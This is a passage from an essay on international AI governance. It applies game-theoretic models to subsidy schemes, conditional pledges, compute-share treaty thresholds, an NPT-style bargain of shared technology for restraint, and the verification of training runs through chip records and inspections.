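| Both choose at once, no subsidies | 10 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 26.8 |
| A goes first, no subsidies | 6 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 22.7 |
| Mutual subsidies | 16 | 17.7 | 10.6 | 28.4 |

If B would otherwise have left A to provide everything, B loses from the scheme and would join only if A also paid it about 3.2. A could afford this because it gains 4.7. If A would otherwise have gone first and contributed nothing, B gains a great deal and A needs a small inducement to join.

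How much money changes hands depends on who does the work. If A provides 10 units and B provides 6, each owes the other 3.75 and the payments cancel out. If A provides all 16, perhaps because the laboratories are on its territory, B owes A 6. For AI, this could mean that countries without frontier developers help pay for evaluators in countries that do have them.

Each jurisdiction has to know how much the other values prevention, but governments are bad at judging this and have reason to misstate their own valuations. They also need a unit of prevention that both can measure, but a week of careful testing may look the same on an invoice as a week of superficial testing. Finally, somebody has to make A pay once B has done the work. No court can reliably force a major power to pay, though both jurisdictions could deposit the money with an international fund beforehand.

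A third jurisdiction adds a political problem. Each jurisdiction would like someone else to subsidise the others' efforts, so Varian lets A set the rate at which B subsidises C, and so on around the group. It is hard to imagine China letting the United States decide how much China pays the EU. The fund that helped developing countries under the Montreal Protocol is a cruder version of the idea, but the members negotiate its budget.

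### Promises that depend on what others do

A government can also take some action alone and promise to do more if others join it. Before the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, the EU promised to cut its emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020 whatever other countries did, and to 30 percent below if other industrialised countries made comparable cuts. *The impact of the unilateral EU commitment* examines this strategy with models of when countries gain by joining an agreement. The EU did not raise its 2020 target to 30 percent. The additional 10 points were probably too small a reward to change US or Japanese policy.

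Such a promise works only if others believe that the government will hold back when they refuse. In the opening example, A loses 5 by adopting the measure alone, so its condition is believable. If the measure averted damage of 20 in A, A would adopt it regardless and B could ignore the condition. The countries most worried about AI are therefore the least able to threaten credibly to do nothing. They could reserve their conditions for measures that would leave them worse off if they acted alone. Australia, for example, gains from incident reports whatever other countries do, whereas a front-runner would want a rival's promise before limiting training.

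Negotiators also have to decide what each country promises. Schmidt and Ockenfels, in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, compared several kinds of commitment in theory and in a laboratory experiment. Individual pledges, as in the Paris Agreement, and complicated packages, as in the Kyoto Protocol, had limited success. A single common commitment, such as a minimum carbon price, may do better. Suppose there are ten similar countries. If one government raises its own pledge by one unit, it contributes one more unit and the total rises by one. If it agrees to raise a common minimum by one unit, it still contributes only one more, but the total rises by ten. A minimum period of testing before release would be a comparable rule for AI, though countries with no developers would lose little from it and might demand too long a period.

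A treaty can bind its members only once enough countries have joined, as the Montreal Protocol did. For AI, the threshold might be a share of the world's computing power. Suppose the United States had 60 percent, China 25 percent and everyone else 15 percent. A threshold of 80 percent could not be met without both the United States and China, so neither could leave the work to the other, but either could block the treaty. A threshold of 70 percent would let the United States and its allies start without China. They would then need trade restrictions, or an offer of something China wanted, to bring it in later.

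### Sharing technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), an unfinished draft, considers what a front-runner might offer a laggard. The draft's model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only 9 have done so, though alliances also helped to keep the number down. In the AI version, the laggard would stop pursuing the most dangerous kind of system, and the front-runner would share some of its other discoveries.

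A front-runner can get a laggard to stop racing by sharing knowledge, even where payments would fail. If the front-runner pays in instalments, it will stop once the laggard can no longer catch up, so the laggard will foresee this and refuse the deal. If it pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the front-runner has a continuing reason to keep its word.

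When winning would bring large rewards, the bargain sometimes requires a moderate gap between the front-runner and the laggard. A laggard that is far behind cannot threaten the front-runner enough to get a deal, while one that is nearly level may prefer to race. Stafford and Trager also show that a bargain can hold even when monitoring is imperfect, which makes it more practical than a treaty that depends on catching every violation.

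Shared knowledge could help the laggard do what it promised to avoid. Critics of the nuclear bargain have long argued that civilian assistance spread weapons technology, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 before testing a bomb. Reactors and bombs are at least different objects, whereas a method that makes a model better at designing medicines may also make it better at designing poisons. A front-runner would therefore have to choose carefully what to share, and tools for testing and containment would be the safest to share first.

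### Checking who is training what

Two sides can agree to mutual restraint more easily when each can see whether the other is complying. Most proposals for verifying this focus on computing power, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas. Trager and colleagues draw on a method that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare a sample of these records with the developer's declared training history.

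Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a secret run used 2 percent of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95 percent.

That calculation assumes that the records are genuine and the chips are registered. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register that gives each chip a unique number, but a register started today would miss many chips already in use.

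Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also list ways to look for undeclared data centres. Some, such as satellite images and records of electricity use, don't need the suspected country's permission, while others depend on inspections or on chips that report their own location. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches, using features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers, but they caution that some of the technology does not exist yet or still needs serious testing. An agreement that needed this equipment could not start immediately, which is a problem if, as Gan argues, growing computing power makes cheating more attractive every month.

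Even perfect records of computing would not show whether a developer had tested its model properly. A foreign auditor would need access to the model or to the methods behind it, which companies and their governments want to keep secret. Trager and colleagues therefore leave inspection to each country's regulator and suggest that the international body might sometimes accept a standard from a front-runner without the technical explanation. That would protect the secrets, but a rival would have to trust the front-runner's judgement of how much safety was enough.
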